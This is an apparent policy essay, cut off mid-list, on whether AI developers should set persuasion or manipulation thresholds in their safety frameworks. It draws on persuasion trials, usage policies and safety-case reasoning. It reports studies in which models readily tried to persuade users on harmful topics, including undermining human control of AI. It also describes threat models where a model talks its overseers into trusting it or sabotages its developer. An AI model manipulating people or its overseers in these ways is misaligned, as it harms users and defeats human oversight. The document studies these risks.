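Anthropic considered persuasion for the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but decided not to include it. Although it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, it said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That version had thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that can do AI research. It had no formal threshold for cyber either, but Anthropic committed to investigating it. The company has revised the policy several times since, so its position may have changed.

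Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it listed the risks covered as cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. The list did not include manipulation, which SB 53 does not require developers to cover.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all said that the science of persuasion risk is immature, but they have responded differently. Anthropic made no commitment in 2024, Google set a provisional threshold and began experiments, and OpenAI removed its existing levels.

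Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, before OpenAI revised its own, and none of them set a threshold for persuasion. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its name with a later OpenAI document, covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Among these four companies, only OpenAI had tracked persuasion, and it later removed the category.

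Mistral, the French developer, signed the EU Code in 2025 and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation in any model the Code's safety chapter covers. Meta declined to sign.

The table gives the position in each developer's document on the date shown. Some of the developers have since revised theirs.

| Developer and document | Persuasion or manipulation threshold | Cyber threshold | Biology threshold |
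|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None; removed in this version | High and Critical | High and Critical |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | One level, labelled exploratory | One level | One level for CBRN, plus a lower Tracked Capability Level |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 System Card (April 2026) | None given; tested with MakeMeSay | None given; tested with hacking challenges | None given; tested against human scores |
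| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | None; not well enough understood | None; under investigation | Two levels for CBRN |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | None | Yes | Yes, as part of CBRN |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | None | Yes | Yes, as part of CBRN |

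## Does persuasion meet the tests for a severe risk?

Persuasion meets the tests only in part, but about as well as AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track. It could plausibly lead to severe harm, most likely through fraud or through influence over people with the power to start a war. Researchers can measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions, but not how much that adds to the risk of mass death or enormous losses. AI has made skilled one-to-one persuasion far cheaper than it was in 2021, though it is still hard to get people to take part in the conversation. Most changes of opinion fade within months, but some decisions people make in the meantime cannot be undone.

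The criteria apply to what future models might do. In April 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and cyber capabilities even though it considered its models too weak to pose severe risks in either area. Persuasion therefore shouldn't fail the criteria just because no current model could cause a catastrophe by persuading people.

### Plausible and severe: four routes to mass harm

Persuasion could cause severe harm in four obvious ways. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

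| Route | How it could reach severe harm | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Election interference | AI conversations move enough votes to change who governs, and the new government starts a war or wrecks the economy | The last step, which depends on what the winners decide to do |
| Incitement | AI persuades many people to attack a group, or to let others attack it | Turning agreement into organised violence |
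| Mass fraud | AI holds millions of scam conversations at once and gets people to send money | Finding enough victims before banks and police respond |
| Influence over a few powerful people | AI persuades a head of government or a military commander to order an attack | Getting access to them, and outweighing their other advisers |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out the loss of a fair election, which is what many people who worry about election interference fear. A chatbot campaign that changed the result of a national election would count as severe only if the new government went on to cause mass deaths or economic ruin, and such a campaign might just as easily keep a dangerous government out. Election interference is a plausible risk, but it mostly fails the severity test because of OpenAI's definition.

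Incitement leads more directly to deaths. In 1994, radio presenters in Rwanda urged listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide in which hundreds of thousands of people died. But soldiers, militias and local officials organised much of the killing, so it is hard to say how many deaths the broadcasts caused. If an AI persuaded people to hate their neighbours, someone would likewise have to organise them.

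Fraud fits the economic half of the definition, but to take $200 billion, a model would have to deceive 200 million people at $1,000 each, or 10 million at $20,000 each. Banks would probably start blocking payments long before losses reached that total, and victims would warn other people. However, OpenAI sets no time limit on the damage, so losses that built up over several years in many countries might count.

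One conversation between an AI model and a powerful person could matter more than millions with voters, and a model already has access to any leader who uses it for advice. But leaders also hear from advisers who disagree, and they usually need other people to carry out a drastic order.

Persuasion meets the plausibility test, since each of these paths is easy to describe. It meets the severity test more narrowly, through fraud, incitement and influence over leaders, and only with models more persuasive than any that researchers have tested. Biological risk meets the severity test far more easily because a contagious pathogen spreads without anyone's consent. A cyberattack does not need consent either, since a compromised machine runs the attacker's code. Persuasion can cause mass harm only if people go along with it, and they can refuse. Their ability to refuse would largely disappear if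 a model reached OpenAI's old critical level, at which it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

### Measurable: what the large trials found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

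A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version, probably the same size, moved them by 8.6. The difference seems to come from how OpenAI trained the model after the initial stage. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A developer therefore can't tell from a new model's size how persuasive it is, and has to test it.

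They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had 2,306 citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the conversations moved candidate preference by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one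 percentage point. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reported that the pro-Harris chatbot had a larger effect on likely Trump voters, moving them by 3.9 points.

Voting intentions changed too. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after people talked to the pro-Trump one. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues found that people who had talked to a candidate's chatbot were 6 to 10 points more likely to choose that candidate than people who had talked to the rival's. These were only stated intentions, and Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

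The most demanding comparison with humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The participants talked either to frontier models or to human persuaders, some of whom could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

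| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how the AI would have replied, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

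The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From a change of opinion to deaths or dollars

OpenAI's criterion requires a test that measures persuasion well and closely tracks the potential for severe harm. There is much less evidence that persuasion tests meet the second requirement.

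A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale can come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. In the 2026 comparison with experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. That is a large change, but it was measured by what people said in a survey.

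The kinds of persuasion that best change people's stated opinions can also differ from those that best get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

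This is a serious problem for a capability threshold based on opinions, because a new model could score higher than its predecessor without being any better at getting people to act, or the reverse. A developer can partly solve the problem by measuring what people do as well as what they think. In the comparison with experts, the AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than handing over a life's savings, and the effect had disappeared about four and a half months later.

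Larger trials can't close the rest of the gap, because researchers can't ethically cause severe harm and are unlikely to recruit presidents as participants. It is also hard to test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which could matter a great deal for someone who talks to a chatbot every day. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied articles and video clips from partisan media and found that the effect of one short item could last up to a week. They concluded that an experiment large enough to detect accumulation would need an unrealistic number of respondents.

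Biology has a similar gap. OpenAI tests whether a model can fix problems in laboratory work, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with its help, or that anyone would release one. Persuasion is in some ways easier to study, because researchers can observe the ability directly in thousands of people. But a model that knows more about making pathogens is presumably more dangerous, other things being equal, and the petition experiments show that it isn't safe to assume the same of a model with a higher persuasion score. Cyber has the smallest gap of the three, since a working attack on a real browser is already most of what an attacker needs.

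Persuasion therefore fails a strict reading of this criterion. If the criterion is read loosely enough to admit biology's indirect tests, persuasion would meet it for fraud and perhaps for elections, provided that developers measured what people do. OpenAI's tests for o1, which relied mainly on raters' impressions, would not be good enough. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that earlier research found that such impressions poorly predict a message's actual effect.

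### Net new: cheap persuaders and scarce listeners

Propagandists, advertisers and call centres were already operating in 2021. AI persuasion is net new only if it lets someone cause a severe harm that they could not have caused with those methods, or could not have caused at the same scale or cost.

The best argument that persuasion meets the tests is based on labour costs. In 2021, anyone who wanted to hold a million persuasive conversations had to pay people to do it. A 14-minute conversation with one of the debaters, who earned £30 an hour, cost £7 before bonuses. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study cost about five cents per conversation to run, although its messages were shorter. The AI also outperformed the debaters.

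Small groups can benefit too. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-source model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

It is hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms, and the adverts that offered people $1 to talk to it reached 8,253 users. Only 73 of them sent it two or more messages. The researchers estimated that showing the same adverts to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, which might decide a very close election but would not amount to mass conversion. Finding and paying participants made up about 98% of the cost of each conversation, so a chatbot that cost nothing to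 run would have saved little. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that a message's total influence depends on both how many people see it and how well it works on each of them.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. They generously assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect in the real world, while adverts would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. If adverts kept 14% of their effect, they would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

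These figures are based on Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as the adverts, but newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI outperformed campaign adverts. On one immigration policy, four of the models raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for an advert. The models' lead was larger on the minimum wage, but there the researchers had to take the advert's effect from their earlier study. More persuasive models increase the effect of each conversation, but they don't make people more willing to start one.

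*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger 2025 trials also found that tailoring added little, less than half a point, but that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. So the main novelty of AI persuasion is an unlimited supply of fast, well-informed conversation partners, and microtargeting matters much less. Even that may overstate the change since 2021, because the human persuaders in the 2026 comparison could not paste in prepared answers, as call-centre staff can.

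Persuasion passes this test for fraud, where staff costs used to limit how many victims a gang could talk to. For elections, AI improves on existing methods but still depends on reaching an audience. The case is weak for incitement, which radio made possible long ago, and for influence over leaders, who have always had flatterers and lobbyists. Cyber risk is also a mix of old and new, since some governments could already carry out sophisticated attacks in 2021. In biology, the newest effect of AI would be to let a novice do what previously took an expert.

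### Instantaneous or irremediable: slow opinions, final decisions

A change of opinion is not an immediate harm, and it can be remedied. It wears off, and in the meantime opponents can argue back, journalists can expose a persuasion campaign, and voters can remove a government at the next election.

Some of these defences are weaker than they sound. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it admitted to being an AI as when it claimed to be human, so labels may not help much. Suspicion of bias seems to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. But people are bad at noticing when an AI misleads them. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated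 to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on those who build and deploy the models than on their audiences. This counts against OpenAI's argument that society has to provide many of the solutions.

An attacker can also choose when to act. A new opinion only has to last until polling day, and a campaign in the final week would lose much less of its effect by then than one that ended months earlier. Even if the opinion later fades, courts rarely order a new election on the grounds that voters believed something false, and nobody can undo a massacre or a missile strike.

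Whether persuasion meets the tests depends on the outcome. Incitement and an attack ordered by a leader clearly do. A changed election usually can't be reversed for several years, though it may not be severe in OpenAI's sense. Fraud meets the tests least well, because losses large enough to be severe would take time to build up and banks could intervene, although many victims would never get their money back.

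OpenAI's wording requires a single risk to meet all five criteria, so it isn't enough for one route to be severe and another to be measurable.

| Route | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference | Yes | Partly | Not by OpenAI's definition | Partly | Yes |
| Incitement | Yes | No | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Mass fraud | Yes | Partly | Possibly | Yes | Partly |
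| Influence over powerful people | Yes | No | Yes | Barely | Yes |

Fraud comes closest to meeting the five criteria, which is odd given that most of the trials and public debate have been about politics. It could meet all five if they are applied generously, but none of the four routes would pass if they are applied strictly.

### Would cyber and self-improvement pass a strict reading?

Cyber would pass the tests at the Critical level, where OpenAI describes a model that could find and carry out attacks on military or industrial systems. Such attacks could plausibly kill thousands of people at once. It is less clear whether cyber would pass at the High level, where the stated risk is that automation increases the volume of existing cyberattacks and "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". OpenAI gives no estimate of deaths or losses for this level, and a similar description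 would fit automated scams. A strict reading of "net new" would also conflict with the definition of High, which covers capabilities that increase existing risks.

AI self-improvement has more trouble meeting the tests. OpenAI tracks it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", but it doesn't say in that passage what they would be. Nothing in 2021 could automate AI research, so self-improvement is more clearly net new than persuasion. But faster research would cause harm only through what it produced, such as a model that helps with weapons or escapes human control. A developer can measure how much a model speeds up research, but that measurement doesn't predict eventual deaths any better than an opinion scale does.

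A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning, because it wants to have made progress on safety and security before a model can improve itself without human help. That is a sensible reason to track a capability whose harm is indirect and uncertain, and it would apply to persuasion too.

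There are still reasons to treat self-improvement and persuasion differently. Self-improvement could make every other risk grow faster than a company can respond, while persuasion is limited by people's attention and willingness to change their minds. Outsiders can also measure persuasion, as the trials show, whereas much of the evidence on self-improvement is available only inside the company. But outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, when it is too late for their results to delay the release.

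These differences might justify putting persuasion a level below self-improvement, but they don't explain why OpenAI also left it out of the Research Categories. OpenAI uses that list partly for capabilities that cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Persuasion fits this description because a model with the wrong aims might persuade the people who check it to trust it, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues raised in 2026. To be consistent, OpenAI would have to explain why uncertain, indirect harm is enough to make self-improvement a tracked category but not to make persuasion even a Research Category.

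## Can usage policies do the work of a capability threshold?

Usage policies can replace a capability threshold only in part. They deal with everyday misuse of persuasion better than a threshold would, because a campaign speech differs from an influence operation mostly in who sends the text and how many copies go out. But a usage policy doesn't show whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last one, and a developer can't enforce it on a stolen copy of the model. OpenAI could fix the first problem with fairly little effort by testing persuasion at every major release, even if a high score didn't delay the release.

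| | Usage policy | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A request or pattern of use that breaks a rule | A test result that puts the model at a set level |
| When it acts | After release, while people use the model | Before release, and sometimes during development |
| Whom it binds | Customers | The developer |
| What evidence it produces | Records of the misuse the developer caught | Measurements of what the model can do |
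| How it fails | Someone breaks the rules unnoticed | The tests miss the ability, or the developer set the level too high |

OpenAI backs up its usage policies with the Model Spec, its description of how models should behave, so the model can refuse a request before any harm is done. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as complementary to the Preparedness Framework. The company applies the framework, the Spec and the usage policies to cyber and biological risk, but only the Spec and the usage policies to persuasion.

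### A model that becomes twice as persuasive

Suppose a developer's current model moves people's opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale in a short conversation, and its successor moves them by 20. That is a bigger jump than the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured between two versions of GPT-4o, but it could have the same cause, a change in training.

If the developer has a threshold at 15 points, it finds out before release that the model has crossed it. It then has to choose safeguards, convince its own reviewers that they work, and protect the model against theft. This may delay the release by some weeks.

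If the developer has only a usage policy, it releases the model on schedule under the same rules as before. A group running hundreds of fake accounts switches to the new model, and investigators look for the same warning signs as last year. The damage the group does before investigators catch it is roughly the number of conversations it completes multiplied by the effect of each one. Monitoring limits the number of conversations, but the effect of each one has doubled. To keep the damage the same, investigators would now have to catch the group after half as many conversations, and they have no way of knowing this.

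It also isn't obvious what safeguards a persuasion threshold would require. A classifier can learn to recognise code that attacks a browser, but a manipulative argument often looks like any other argument. The developer would probably check the identity of customers who run public chatbots, cap the number of conversations one customer can automate, and monitor more closely. Those are mostly the tools of a usage policy, so the threshold would lead to a stricter policy, but the developer would know it needed one and would have to show that it worked.

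A threshold also depends on a good test. Kowal and colleagues point out that in Google's trial of Gemini 3 Pro, the average odds that someone changed their beliefs were about twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars were too wide for Google to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more persuasive. That is a reasonable guess from the averages, but the wide error bars make the evidence weak.

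Larger trials are affordable. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points (a plausible assumption), a trial with about 200 people split between the two models has an 80% chance of detecting the jump from 10 points to 20. Detecting a jump from 10 to 13 takes about 2,200 people.

### What usage policies do better

People often use persuasion for good reasons. A charity writes an appeal, a doctor urges a patient to stop smoking, and a tenant asks the landlord to fix the boiler. A model that refused to help with persuasion would be useless for much ordinary writing. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more contagious.

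Tests before release can't detect intent or scale, and OpenAI's rules for campaigns depend on both. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, campaign staff may use its models to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails or texts at scale, although the same paragraph could appear in the speech and in the emails.

Investigators also usually have time to stop an influence operation. It may need weeks and thousands of contacts to achieve anything, and each contact is another chance to detect it. Closing the accounts then prevents further messages. There is no comparable way to stop a contagious pathogen once it has been released, and this difference is the best argument for OpenAI's view that monitoring suits manipulation better than testing does.

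Developers can also adjust usage policies for events such as elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that, before the US midterms, the company began to answer requests for images of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations, which are harder to pass off as photographs. Policies cover small harms as well, such as a scam that takes one pensioner's savings, which breaks OpenAI's rules but falls far below a threshold defined by thousands of deaths.

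A defender of thresholds can fairly reply that legitimate use is a problem for cyber too. Security researchers find and exploit flaws for a living, yet OpenAI set a cyber threshold and runs a special access programme so that they can keep working. A persuasion threshold wouldn't require the model to refuse every persuasive request either. The argument from time is stronger, but it fails when the target has a deadline, such as an election in three days, or when one person's decision would be enough.

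### What thresholds do better

OpenAI can enforce its usage policies only where it controls access to the model. Someone who steals a model can remove its refusals and use it without being monitored, and so can anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. The developer can prevent this only before the theft or publication, so it needs to know by then how dangerous the model is.

Unlike a usage policy, a capability threshold also doesn't depend on catching people who misuse the model. Someone running a propaganda campaign can evade detection by spreading the work over many accounts, describing the campaign as marketing, or posting ChatGPT's text where OpenAI can't see it.

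A usage policy requires the developer to give up little at launch, whereas a capability threshold can delay a product the company wants to sell. OpenAI wrote both sets of rules for itself and can change either, but it can relax a usage policy one customer at a time. Its *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions for approved partners.

For most models, guarding one company's weights against theft achieves little, because a propagandist may be able to use a free model that is nearly as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues got a small open-source model to match the persuasiveness of an older version of GPT-4o. But this argument doesn't apply to a model that has just become twice as persuasive as its rivals, which is the kind a threshold is meant to catch.

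### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI's usage policies, effective 20 November 2026, forbid customers from using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit people's vulnerabilities. The banned uses include scams, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting).

These clauses have barely changed. The wording is the same in a November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*. OpenAI's changelog lists two revisions since the company removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and neither entry mentions persuasion. The first revision, in October 2025, created a single set of rules for all OpenAI products. The second, a year later, dealt mainly with training other models on OpenAI's outputs, protecting young people, and high-stakes uses.

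OpenAI defines political campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. It bans using its models to run a public campaign chatbot or to choose which message each voter gets, and it bans personalised campaign messages even if a human reviews them. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Mass messaging about an issue, such as immigration in general, falls outside the definition of campaigning, though it might break the rules on lobbying or manipulation. Most of the large persuasion trials were about issues.

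The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sets a different limit. It forbids OpenAI's models to produce content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor the companies that build on the models can override this rule. The models may still write political persuasion for a broad audience, such as a speech in favour of a candidate.

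The rule applies even when users ask the model to persuade them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two who cares about AI policy asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

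OpenAI justifies this caution by citing its models' advancing persuasion capabilities, which its own framework no longer requires it to measure. If the company did measure them, it might choose a different rule. The Spec restricts tailoring, which added very little persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. Conversation added much more, but OpenAI restricts it mainly by banning campaign chatbots, which it has to find before it can shut them down.

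Rules about political speech are also harder to agree on than most. When OpenAI compared people's preferences with a model's rankings based on the Model Spec, the two matched about 80% of the time. Political content was one of the areas where the disagreements clustered.

### Do the models follow the rules?

A rule in the Spec protects people only if models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against such published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed them 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully match the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for tracking this gap, and OpenAI reports that newer models have complied better.

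Kowal and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, told models to persuade a user of various claims and counted how often the models tried. The topics ranged from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. Leading models almost always refuse direct requests for help with a crime, but in August 2025 many of them would readily try to persuade someone else to commit the same crime.

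| Model | Test | How often it tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2025 | Nearly always |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | Almost always |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | Much less often than Gemini 3 Pro |

Among the four models that Kowal and colleagues highlight from the first round (the two Gemini models, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus), the lowest rate of attempted persuasion was about a quarter. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed a sentence calling the task a research study and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. Rates for successive versions of Gemini Pro rose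 and fell with no clear trend.

These results favor usage policies. OpenAI still tracked persuasion when it released GPT-4o, which readily tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories. It had dropped the category by the time it released GPT-5.1, which refused far more often. Google had added its manipulation threshold before it released Gemini 3 Pro. Evidently a company can train a model to refuse without setting a threshold, and a threshold does not increase refusals while the model stays below it.

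But GPT-5.1 refused mainly on topics that almost everyone finds abhorrent. When asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, it refused only 15% to 20% of the time. A far more persuasive successor that refused at the same rates could do a lot of harm. OpenAI has since released newer models, whose refusal rates may differ.

### What threat reports can and can't show

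Since February 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports on the covert influence operations and other abuse its investigators find. The company can restrict or close the accounts involved.

OpenAI announced two such cases on 8 October 2026, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The social media comments they wrote with AI seem to have attracted little attention.

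In both cases the material reached its audience through older methods, such as a respectable-looking institute and editors who accepted articles from strangers. A threshold for persuasive conversation might not have affected either case. The two cases also support the claim that investigators can interrupt this kind of harm, although in the Russian case they did so only after some of the harm had occurred.

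OpenAI's reports include only operations that somebody found, and clumsy operations are presumably easier to find. The modest reach of many known cases could therefore mean that AI propaganda seldom works, or that the successful campaigns have gone undetected. Operations conducted through private conversations are especially hard for outsiders to find, because they leave no public posts for a journalist or an academic to trace.

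Comparing two companies' findings is one way to estimate the missing number. Suppose OpenAI finds 20 operations that use its models, a social media company independently finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. OpenAI then found a third of the operations on the other company's list. If it found the same share of all such operations, the total would be about 60. In practice, companies share leads, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

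A more direct method is to run harmless imitation campaigns and count how many the investigators catch. OpenAI would have to commission or permit this, since its usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing". The resulting detection rate would be the closest equivalent to a test score for a usage policy, and much more informative about the policy than a list of closed accounts.

### Can anyone write a usable threshold?

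METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published a template for developers who want to comply with the EU Code of Practice. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), includes a note that a developer should define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation, but it has only an ellipsis where the tier should be. The August and November 2025 versions both have this gap.

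METR warns that the document is an example, not its ideal framework, and it leaves other blanks for developers to fill. But it did write tiers for the other risks. In the August draft, METR puts a model in the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The biology tier covers models that greatly help non-experts make weapons that could kill more than 100 people. To measure this, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it scores about as well as three existing models whose developers had already taken precautions. It could not have done the same for manipulation, because neither OpenAI nor Google had rated a model as dangerous enough in that area to serve as a reference.

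METR listed safeguards for the manipulation tier without defining its capability threshold. The safeguards include a usage policy against manipulation, monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, filters, and cooperation with social media platforms. It seems to have been easier to specify safeguards than to say how manipulative a model must be to require them. Unlike the cyber and biology tiers, this tier lists no protection against model theft.

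Google has written a threshold, but half of it depends on expected harm, which no trial can measure. A fully measurable threshold is not hard to write. For example, a developer could say that a model crosses the threshold if volunteers who talk to it give away twice as much of their own money as volunteers who talk to professional fundraisers.

The multiple is hard to set. In the comparison by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI raised donations by three times as much as the fundraisers did, so today's models would already exceed a threshold of "twice", at least with £1 at stake. The developer could change "twice" to "ten times", but nobody has evidence connecting any particular multiple to losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem in biology and set provisional numbers after consulting experts. It could do the same for persuasion, although it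 would have less evidence for the numbers.

How much an arbitrary numerical threshold matters depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If the release stops, a threshold set too low blocks a useful product, and one set too high never has any effect. If the developer only reviews the model and monitors it more closely, a false alarm takes a few weeks of staff time.

### Measuring without an automatic stop

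This suggests a combined design. A developer would run the same trial on people before every major release, measure what they do with their money as well as what they think, and publish the results with margins of error. No score would block a release, but if the score rose by a set amount over the previous model's, say a quarter, the developer would have to tighten its limits on automated accounts, extend its monitoring and warn the large platforms. The developer whose model went from 10 points to 20 would have to do all this before launch.

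An obvious objection is that developers ignore measurements that have no consequences. OpenAI's old medium rating was close to this design, and the company dropped it because it played no part in operations. Developers would therefore have to write down in advance what steps they will take after an increase, and someone other than the product team would have to check that they took them. Measurement alone would not satisfy the EU Code either, because the Code also requires risk tiers.

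Persuasion could also count towards a threshold for another risk. METR's November draft includes extreme or superhuman persuasion among the signs that a model may be able to sabotage its own developer, presumably because such a model could talk staff into trusting it. A usage policy would not prevent this, since it binds customers, not the model.

OpenAI could start within its existing process by making persuasion a Research Category. This would commit it to working on better tests but would not restrict which models it could release.

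## What can a developer claim a model is unable to do if persuasion is unrated?

A developer that doesn't rate persuasion can still claim that its model lacks particular abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. But it can't claim without qualification that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, because a model that is poor at hacking and biology might still persuade people to act for it. If nobody has tested for that, the broader claim depends on an assumption that the model can't do it.

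### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is one way to make a safety case, which is an argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Six British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how AI developers could make them. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible security service vouches for its safety (deference).

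An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction on it. It has six parts:

1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the strategies that users or the model itself could use to cause a catastrophe.
2. For each strategy, the team designs a safe "proxy task" that any model capable of the strategy could do.
3. The model fails these tasks even after the developer has trained it on human demonstrations of them.
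4. That training reliably brings out what the model can do.
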